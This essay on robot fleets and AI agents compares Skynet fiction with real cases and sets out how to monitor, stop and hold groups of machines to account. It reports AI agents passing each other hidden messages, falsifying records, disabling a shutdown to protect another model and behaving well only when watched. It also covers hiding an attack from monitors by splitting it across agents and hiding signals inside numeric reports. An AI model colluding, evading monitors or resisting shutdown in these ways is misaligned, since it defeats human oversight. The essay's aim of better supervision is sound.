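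The films' humanoid soldiers are much further from reality. DW checked a viral video of "Terminator-like" Chinese robots at shooting practice and found that it was AI-generated, with figures based on a commercial Unitree model. Real humanoids still fall over. Several lost control, crashed into barriers or broke at the waist during preparations for robotics events in Beijing in August 2026, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an AI-generated summary. An earlier entry, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), describes one that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. These cases involved malfunctions of individual robots.

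Skynet's factories mass-produce its soldiers without human suppliers. Real robots also work in factories, but they don't control them. In August 2025, the Chinese company AgiBot announced that a car-parts maker had bought nearly 100 of its two-armed wheeled robots for a plant in Sichuan. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) calls this China's first large-scale commercial use of such robots. To reproduce themselves, the robots would also need chips, motors, metals, electricity and transport, all of which come from other companies that employ people. This dependence is a strong safeguard today, although it would weaken if those suppliers automated too.

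**Secrecy.** Colossus and Guardian hide their plans in a code, and when Byerley asks one of Asimov's Machines about its errors, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." OpenAI's agents mostly wrote to each other in language people could read. Staff found the messages but misjudged them, much as Byerley spotted the pattern of errors but blamed the wrong party. Secrecy is still a reasonable worry, because some of those agents falsified records.

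The less famous stories are closer to real machines. The most realistic elements are an order with poorly set limits, a system that protects itself so that it can do its job, and people who hand over control because the machines are useful, while the least realistic is the robot army.

### Real systems called Skynet

At least three real systems are also called Skynet, so readers can easily mistake a headline about one of them for news of a machine uprising.

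The oldest real system named Skynet is a series of British military communications satellites. The first went into orbit in 1969, fifteen years before *The Terminator*. The satellites relay messages for the armed forces and don't decide whom to attack.

China's Skynet is a state-run network of surveillance cameras. Its name, *Tianwang*, comes from an old saying that heaven's net has wide meshes but lets nothing through. The system can help police find a person in a crowd, which raises the question of how much power connected machines give to whoever controls them. In this case the state holds that power, and there is no sign that the cameras pursue an aim of their own.

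The American programme is the closest of the three to the fiction. The National Security Agency used SKYNET to search mobile phone records for patterns typical of terrorist couriers, such as frequent SIM card changes. Leaked slides published in 2015 show that it gave a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. A journalist who travels to meet militants can leave much the same phone records as a courier.

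Even a small error rate matters when a program searches a whole population. At a false-positive rate of 0.008%, a figure mentioned in press coverage, a search of 10 million innocent people would wrongly flag 800. If there were also 100 real couriers and the program found them all, eight in nine of the people it flagged would still be innocent. Critics feared that such errors could lead to drone strikes, but it is disputed whether the program's output ever led to a death. The danger here comes from officials who trust a score too much, and it exists even if the program never resists anyone.

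### The robots that left a showroom

In November 2024 a video spread in China that seemed to show real robots forming a group. Feng's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* describes the scene, which a surveillance camera recorded one midnight in August. A small white robot called Erbai approaches several larger robots in a dark exhibition hall and asks whether they are working overtime. One answers that they never get off work and have no home. Erbai invites them to come home with it, and they follow. Gamereactor joked in *Tiny robot launches AI revolution in shocking video* that the Skynet future had arrived.

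The person behind the video later explained that she had ordered Erbai to do this as a test. According to King of Computer Media's *China's AI robot "Er Bai" actually led a great escape* (2024), she arranged it with the Shanghai company that owned the exhibition robots, and Erbai received their operating protocols and the permissions to use them. Twelve robots followed it but never left the building because the main door had no network connection.

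Other reports conflict on the details.

- Deccan Herald reports the manufacturer's statement that the whole scene was staged as a test, but adds that nobody had expected the larger robots to follow. Gulf News' *Caught on video* agrees that it was an experiment with the Shanghai company's consent, yet relays the companies' claim that it was neither scripted nor staged.
- Both newspapers also repeat the Shanghai company's claim that Erbai had managed to get into its robots' protocols, which sounds like a break-in. King of Computer Media describes the access as part of the arrangement.
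- Feng names the maker as Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, while Gulf News names the much better-known Unitree.

The accounts agree that a person gave the order and that the other company had agreed to it, which rules out a spontaneous escape. It remains unclear whether anyone wrote the dialogue in advance, but the dialogue may not have mattered. Deccan Herald reports that Erbai used the command "Go home", and a robot with permission to send that command wouldn't need to persuade the others. The larger robots could have followed even if Erbai had never mentioned overtime.

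The group was not a machine coalition, because its aim came from the people who set up the test. The video does show a more ordinary weakness, which is that a machine with the right permissions can move another company's robots. A thief with stolen permissions could do the same. The door stopped the robots only because nobody had connected it.

### What surveys show about public fear

Many people are uneasy about AI and robots, but how many depends heavily on the question asked. In the United States, the Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The sharp rise followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Terminator had been out for almost forty years by then, so the film can't easily explain the timing.

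Science fiction may still affect who fears robots and AI. Liang and Lee (2017), in *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a representative American survey and found that about 26% of people reported heightened fear. People who consumed more science fiction tended to be more afraid, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and income. The study doesn't establish that the stories caused the fear, since anxious people might also be drawn to them. People who feared robots and AI also tended to fear loneliness and unemployment, which suggests that the survey partly measured general anxiety.

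Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of people in Britain what AI is. In *Scary Robots*, they report that 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. They also presented eight common ideas about AI's future, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two produced more excitement than concern: that AI would make life easier and that it would extend people's lives.

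Attitudes to physical robots have often been warmer. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 70% of respondents had a positive view of robots, although 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. People seem to judge robots partly by the job they do. In 2017, 61% had a positive view, but the question also covered artificial intelligence that year, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

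These surveys provide little information about concern over machine coalitions in particular. People who worry about AI may be thinking of a lost job, a false video or a single powerful system, and they would all give the same answer to a general question about concern.

### Does the image distract or inform?

Critics of the Skynet image argue that it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued more broadly that talk of AI destroying humanity serves technology companies and hinders regulation of present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The equivalent complaint about robots would be that a city preparing for an uprising may neglect blocked ambulances, unanswered emergency hotlines and noise at 4 a.m.

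Some people who take extreme risks seriously also dislike the image of robots with glowing red eyes, because they think it makes a serious argument look childish. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the real worry is a very competent system whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it is malicious or conscious. On this view, anyone who learns that the red-eyed robots don't exist may dismiss the argument too.

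Still, the film conveys more clearly than most technical papers that a government might give a system control of something vital and then find it difficult, or too late, to switch it off. People also needed some picture of machines acting together against their operators' wishes before there was a real example. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made it harder to dismiss the idea as fiction.

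Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every case, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

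This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear drives out another in people's minds. It doesn't settle the matter for governments, because a parliamentary committee that spends a month on rogue superintelligence has a month less for robotaxi hotlines. The experiments also used headlines, which people read in seconds, rather than films they had known since childhood.

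The stronger objection to the Skynet image is that it leads people to look for the wrong warning signs. In the film, the danger begins when one machine becomes self-aware and its operators try to switch it off. At OpenAI, the early sign was a set of notes between agents. The showroom video looked like the start of a revolt, but a person had ordered it. A city official preparing for robot fleets would learn more from Williamson's story, in which the humanoids' takeover starts with a free trial and a contract.

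## Supervising, stopping and holding a robot group to account

A city has the most influence over a robot fleet before it signs the contract or grants the permit. It can then demand the data it will need to check the robots, a way to stop them, and a company that takes responsibility for any damage they cause. Each of these is harder to secure for a group than for a single machine.

### Working out what no camera saw

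A supervisor rarely sees everything a group does. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) showed how much a monitoring program can deduce from incomplete footage. In its example, three robots serve six offices, a to f, and at each step every robot moves along a corridor to another office. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only three corridors, all leading to or from office b.

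Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, a camera records robot 1 moving to b, which is empty. The other two move off camera, and both break the rule. The monitor can work this out as follows:

- At the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving office a, so robot 3 must have entered a in the first step. Robot 1 was in a when that step began. Criado and Such call this an *identified* violation, because the monitor has established the exact move.
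- Robot 2 started in d, where the corridors lead only to a and e. Both offices were occupied when the step began, so robot 2 broke the rule whichever way it went. This is a *discovered* violation, because the monitor has established that the robot broke the rule but not by which move.

The thorough version of the method lists every combination of moves the unseen robots could have made, discards those that contradict the footage, and accepts only the moves that appear in every remaining combination. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so a faster version considers each robot separately. Criado and Such tested the faster version in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots.

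| Corridors with a camera | Violations found from footage alone | Identified with deduction | Also discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Deduction works best where robots have few options. In buildings with only as many corridors as offices, the monitor identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% from footage alone. One-way streets like Shoham and Tennenholtz's could therefore make robots easier to check as well as less likely to collide.

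The method never wrongly accuses a robot, but only if the monitor has a complete map, the robots' starting positions and a correct description of what they can do. The simulated robots also moved at random. Robots trying to avoid detection would favour corridors without cameras, so the detection rates would probably fall. It is also harder to prove that robots neglected a duty than that they broke a ban. To establish that no robot fetched the blood, for example, the monitor has to account for every robot's moves.

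A noise meter at the house front can't separate one company's noise from another's, but inspectors can again use deduction. In the earlier example, company A reported half its noise, so the reports added up to 6 units while the real total was 7.8. If inspectors confirm that companies B and C really made the 2.6 and 1.6 units they reported, the remaining 3.6 must be A's, twice what it declared. But the meter has to be very accurate. An error of one decibel changes the estimated sound power by about a quarter, or 2 units here, which is more than the 1.8 units A hid.

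### How large a penalty has to be

Random audits can make up for gaps in monitoring if the penalty is large enough. When companies A and B colluded on their noise reports, each earned 10 a night instead of 6, a gain of 4. Suppose the city audits one night in ten, and an audit always exposes a false report. A penalty F then costs each company 0.1 · F a night on average, so collusion stops paying when

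0.1 · F > 4, or F > 40.

In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If the gain is 40 and audits miss half of the false reports, the penalty has to exceed 80.

A smaller penalty can still make collusion less stable. With a penalty of F = 20, collusion earns an average of 8 a night, and the weight the companies must place on the future to sustain it rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Good records also reduce the penalty required. If each audit covers every night since the previous one, every false report is eventually caught, so a penalty of a little over 4 per false night would be enough, ignoring the effect of delay.

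The calculation assumes that the company can pay and that it cares. A small operator might go bankrupt before paying. In *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the driverless-car specialist Philip Koopman told ABC7 News that a large company might hardly notice fines of several hundred dollars. He also saw some validity in the argument that just keeping score will motivate a company.

A penalty also has to affect whatever decides what to report. If a learning program writes the reports and the legal department pays the fines, the program goes on as before until somebody changes its training or replaces it. Audit dates also need to be unpredictable, because some of the models that protected other models behaved well only when they appeared to be being watched.

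### Cut the links or record them

The simplest way to keep machines from conspiring would be to stop them from exchanging messages. At DeepMind, a shared library spread a false method of proof from one agent to others. It could not have spread this way if the agents had worked separately. Separation also makes an infected or mistaken robot less likely to affect the rest.

Cutting the links between robots may not prevent collusion. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately when they used a package store to leave each other messages, and pricing programs have colluded just by tracking each other's prices. Robots can observe each other's movements in the same way. Cutting the links would also remove their legitimate benefits, because three delivery companies can't share a noise cap efficiently without exchanging figures.

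The alternative is to give machines an open channel and record it. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face largely because the agents had left tens of thousands of readable messages. An official channel might also make machines less likely to improvise another, though no experiment described so far has tested this. But a record is useful only if somebody reads it and acts, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after finding the messages.

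The reader also needs the record of the whole group. Anderson describes a spying campaign in which hackers had Claude divide the work into subtasks that each looked harmless, then gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring at first missed the attack because no single subtask revealed it. Similarly, inspecting one hospital robot could show that it always gives the painkiller on time without revealing what the group is doing.

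No person can read 70,000 messages in time, so another AI model has to do much of the reading. Anderson recommends a monitor from a different family of models, since copies of one model may fail in the same situation. He also warns that if agents are still rewarded more for misbehaving, a monitor gives them a reason to hide their misbehaviour better, possibly in coded messages. A monitor from a different family is still worth having, but the operator also has to stop rewarding the misbehaviour.

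A narrow channel through the city would be safer for the street than open conversation or silence. Each company would send the city one number, its planned noise, and receive only a price in return. The companies' robots would not need to talk to each other, and rivals would not see each other's figures. Numbers can still carry a hidden message if the companies can see them. A choice among ten noise levels carries at most about 3.3 bits, so a report every minute for eight hours could carry nearly 1,600 bits, enough for a text of 200 characters. Hourly reports would carry at most 27 bits over the same period. But every company would then depend on the city's program, so the robots need a fixed fallback for when it stops working, such as four places for A and three each for B and C.

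### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Seeing a problem helps only if the supervisor can intervene. Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known argument that an agent might allow this if it is unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to its supervisor. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot asks first, the supervisor allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 2 on average.

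This reasoning can fail when there is a second agent. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that agents which are each corrigible alone can form a group that is not corrigible. An earlier version of their paper gives a simple example in which two countries each have a cyber-defence system, and both systems detect the same threat. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to system 1, and the second is the payoff to system 2.

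| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| System 1 is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. An inspector who tests it alone will conclude that it is safe. If both systems are on and wait, each gets 6, and neither gains by switching. But if system 1 expects system 2 to act, it will act too, because acting gets it 3 and waiting only 2. Both acting is therefore also stable, although each system would be better off if both waited.

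If system 1 expects system 2 to act with probability q and otherwise to wait, acting is worth 4 − q and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so acting is better once q exceeds two thirds. Each system therefore has reason to act if it considers the other likely enough to go first, even if neither wants power or dislikes its supervisor.

In this example the two countries have opposing interests. The final version of the paper covers agents that serve the same person and share a payoff but disagree about what it will be. The person sometimes chooses wrongly, so an agent that is confident enough would rather not ask. If two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values, agents that wait when alone also wait together, because the other agent's contribution is the same whatever this one does. Two robots delivering in different districts might come close to this. But the result no longer holds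 if the joint value differs even slightly from the sum. With the paper's standard settings, an agent waits as long as it expects its own action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects to add 0.4 alone expects to add 0.55 when the other acts, so it stops waiting.

The proof shows that this behaviour is possible, but doesn't estimate how often real agents would behave this way. In the paper's main example, about two advertising campaigns, each agent alone prefers waiting by only 0.49 to 0.48, so a small influence is enough to change its choice. The model has only two agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate. Agrawal and colleagues point out that communication could help them agree to wait or let them mislead each other. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent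 Games*, had earlier analysed simpler games in which two agents can always ask a person for supervision.

Operators should test robots in pairs and groups, with the others switched on and apparently about to act. They can also remove the advantage of going first by requiring approval for each system to act and putting that control on hardware the system can't change. Neither system then has to worry that the other will act without approval. Where this is impossible, a stop order should tell each robot that the others have received it too. Halpern and Moses' proof rules out perfect certainty about this over an unreliable link, but in the example each system will hold back if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to act.

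### The danger of stopping everything at once

A single command that halts every robot can do as much damage as the fault it is meant to contain. In Wuhan, cars that stopped left passengers in the middle of a ring road. A hospital robot might halt while carrying blood that a surgeon is waiting for. Drones can't stop in the air for long. If 40 of them share five landing pads and each landing takes a minute, the last ones land after eight minutes, provided their batteries last that long. A criminal who gained access to the command could also use it to paralyse a city. After a halt, robots that all restart together may overload the junction manager or the remote staff.

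It is safer to decide in advance how each kind of robot should respond to a stop order. A taxi could clear the junction and park, while a hospital robot could finish handing over its load. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) proposes that swarms have equipment for recovering robots one at a time or all together. If only a small cluster behaves strangely, staff may be able to remove it while the rest continue. After a serious accident, they would withdraw the whole swarm.

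A stop order also has to reach the robots. In case it doesn't, the operator or city can use a permit that expires unless they renew it. If a permit lasts 30 minutes and the robot renews it every minute, the fleet can keep working through a connection loss of up to 29 minutes. But a robot can also keep working for almost half an hour after the city refuses to renew its permit. A shorter permit stops the robot sooner, but makes a brief network fault more likely to stop the whole fleet. Permits only work if the robot can't alter the part that enforces them.

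### Powers over whole fleets

California has some of the most detailed rules for directing a fleet. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions, which carry out a 2024 state law, took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Local emergency officials can now send an electronic message marking out an area to clear. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under the definition in the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the instruction lasts as long as the official specifies and can be extended.

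Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Dispatchers waited far longer during the San Francisco blackout. Police can report a vehicle's traffic violation to its manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours, Inside Global Tech reports. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate, when public safety requires it.

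These powers would have helped in the blackout, but probably not with every car. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and a car stuck behind another or without a connection will stay where it is. Officials also have to foresee which streets they need. The rules mainly deal with one company at a time. If three companies redirect their cars around the same closed area, each may choose the same side street, and a cap on each fleet doesn't limit the total unless somebody adds up the caps. The regulations cover vehicles on roads, so a city has to write similar duties into its own permits for pavement robots.

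Other countries concentrate on who is in charge. Since 2021, German law has required a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate a driverless car or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicles drive themselves. In European drone airspace, controllers can temporarily change the boundaries to keep drones away from crewed aircraft. This power is closer to California's power to clear an area because it applies to every operator there.

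From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a machine and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe place. The requirement applies to each machine individually and does not ensure that stopping all of them together is safe.

### Separate questions for the robot and the swarm

Winfield and colleagues set out a way to govern a swarm from the first proposal until the robots are scrapped. Residents, officials, lawyers and other affected people review the idea before anyone designs the robots, and they can reject it. Once the swarm is running, a governance board watches it closely for a trial period. The board can demand changes. An independent investigator uses the robots' recorded data to examine accidents.

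The framework separates questions about one robot from questions about the swarm. It takes ten questions from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert, three about individual robots and seven about the whole swarm or its use. Three issues appear at both levels.

| Issue | Individual robot | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Can one robot hurt someone? | Can the behaviour that emerges from the group hurt someone? |
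| Unsafe behaviour | Can one robot's behaviour make operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the group behaviour make it unsafe? |
| Security | Can someone hack one robot? | Can someone subvert the group behaviour? |

The other questions about the swarm as a whole are whether its use is ethical and legal, whether anyone can analyse a failure, and whether users can intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour.

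One of the paper's worked examples is a swarm of courier robots that neighbourhoods own and share. Before deployment, a team lists what could go wrong, rates each risk and proposes a remedy. It rates public distrust and unequal access as high risks, and unwanted deliveries as a low one. Collisions and obstructions are a medium risk. A single robot might trip someone, so it should be small and visible, stop before a collision and make a sound when something gets too close. The swarm might gather on a road or at a hospital entrance, so its control rules should prevent crowding.

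Applying both sets of questions shows that these remedies conflict. If each robot stops whenever another comes near, a few robots meeting at the hospital door may all stop there. If each also makes a warning sound, they could end up sounding warnings at each other, much as Waymo's cars honked at each other in a parking lot. A team would have to test the remedies together, in a simulation and then with real robots. The framework provides for both kinds of trial and for a second risk review before deployment.

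The example is fictional, and Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial robot swarms when they wrote. They acknowledge that this kind of risk assessment is subjective and may miss something. They also claim too confidently that a swarm has no common point of failure because it has no central controller. Its robots typically share a design, so a flaw in their software can affect all of them. Still, the division into two levels is useful because assessors must examine the swarm even if each robot has a good safety record.

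### Who answers for a joint breach

A robot often has several makers, even before it interacts with another company's machines. An essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that different people may have written or built an open robot's hardware, operating system and individual programs, and any of them could be responsible for an accident. *Liability for robots I* finds no general formulation of liability for robot accidents and notes that proposed solutions differ between jurisdictions. A networked robot also depends on suppliers of maps, connections and cloud services. If Weng was right that networks move risk from the street into the virtual world, an injured person may have to trace the fault to data that no longer exists by the time of trial.

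The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes some claims for harm caused by robots easier. It explicitly covers software, faults introduced by updates, and some digital services that products depend on. In deciding whether a robot was defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of connecting it to other products. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

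If robots from companies A and B collide and injure a pedestrian, and defects in both contributed, the pedestrian can claim full compensation from either manufacturer, and the two then divide the cost. This protects the victim well, but only when there is a defect. If each robot was reasonably safe on its own and only the combination was dangerous, both manufacturers may argue that their product was not defective. The rule on connected products weakens that argument when the combination was foreseeable.

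The Machinery Regulation has a similar gap. If machines are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole, it treats them as one machine, with a manufacturer who has duties for the whole. This might cover robots that one company designs to work together, but it would not cover three rivals' robots that happen to share a street, so that group has no manufacturer.

If the eleven robots break the noise cap but injure nobody, product liability law is usually of no help, because it compensates people for injury and certain kinds of damage. The city has to rely on its permits. It could divide a fine of 1,100 in several ways:

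- By robot, A would pay 400, B 300 and C 400. But A and B did nothing differently on the night C sent an extra robot.
- If the last to enter pays, C owes the full 1,100. This is fairer if the city has a reliable record of the order of entry.
- If the city can collect the full amount from any company, it is sure of its money, but it may punish whichever company is easiest to find.

It would be better to give each company duties it can carry out alone, such as obtaining a place before a robot enters, reporting truthfully and leaving on request. C would then be liable for entering without a place, and the city would not need to decide which robot's noise pushed the street over the cap. If all the companies kept these duties and the street still exceeded the cap, the scheme would be at fault, and the city should answer for it.

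### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law covers companies that cooperate against their customers, but it generally requires some kind of agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal agreement. Neither law prohibits a company from observing its rivals and adapting to them on its own.

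This limit is sensible because two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can read each other's prices, and a court could hardly order one of them to ignore the other's sign. But pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by reading each other's prices. Their owners may never have communicated, and the programs have no intentions that a court could establish in the usual way.

The law works better when people have agreed on something or knowingly gone along with it. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million because carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. The *Eturas* case of 2016 concerned travel agents who shared a booking system. The EU's Court of Justice held that agents who knew of a message announcing a limit on discounts could be presumed to have joined the collusion unless they distanced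 themselves from it. Delivery companies might be in a similar position if they knowingly bought the same timetable for evading a noise meter, but probably not if their programs found it separately.

The economist Joseph Harrington (2018) proposed prohibiting certain kinds of pricing program in themselves, so that an authority could examine the program instead of looking for an agreement. This takes advantage of the fact that an authority can rerun a program, but not a person, under controlled conditions. But Keppo and colleagues found that whether a program colludes also depends on its partner, so an authority would have to test programs in combination and repeat the tests when any of them changed.

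The city doesn't need competition law to deal with false noise reports, because a false report breaks the permit whether or not anyone agreed to it. The gap in competition law matters more for prices and for dividing up streets, where each company's choice may be lawful by itself.

### A charter for dealings between machines

Hutan Ashrafian, a surgeon and lecturer, proposed in *Nature* in 2015 that the rules should cover how machines treat each other. *Do Robots Need Behavioral 'Laws' For Interacting With Other Robots?* (siddesu, 2015) quotes his call for an international charter for AIs, equivalent to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Ashrafian hoped the charter would steer engineers towards "morally considerate" machines. He also wanted national and international policies on safe AI to address dealings between AIs.

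Readers of the post on Slashdot, a technology forum, were mostly scornful. One argued that robots are property, so if one person's machine breaks another's, the owner of the broken machine can already sue. Another complained that even Asimov's laws are too vague to program and asked how anyone would implement "be excellent to each other".

The objection about property is convincing when robots damage each other, but it doesn't cover robots that cooperate in ways that harm other people. If two companies' machines help each other hide their noise, neither owner has a reason to sue, and the neighbours suffer the noise. The objection about vagueness is stronger. Engineers can write precise rules for dealings between machines when the subject is narrow, as the standard for sharing drone flight plans shows, but a general duty of consideration gives them little to test.

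Such a duty could also do harm, since the language models that disabled a shutdown to protect another model were, in a sense, being considerate. A charter for networked robots would be more useful if it required them to report truthfully to each other's supervisors, to respect a stop order addressed to another machine, and never to help that machine evade it.
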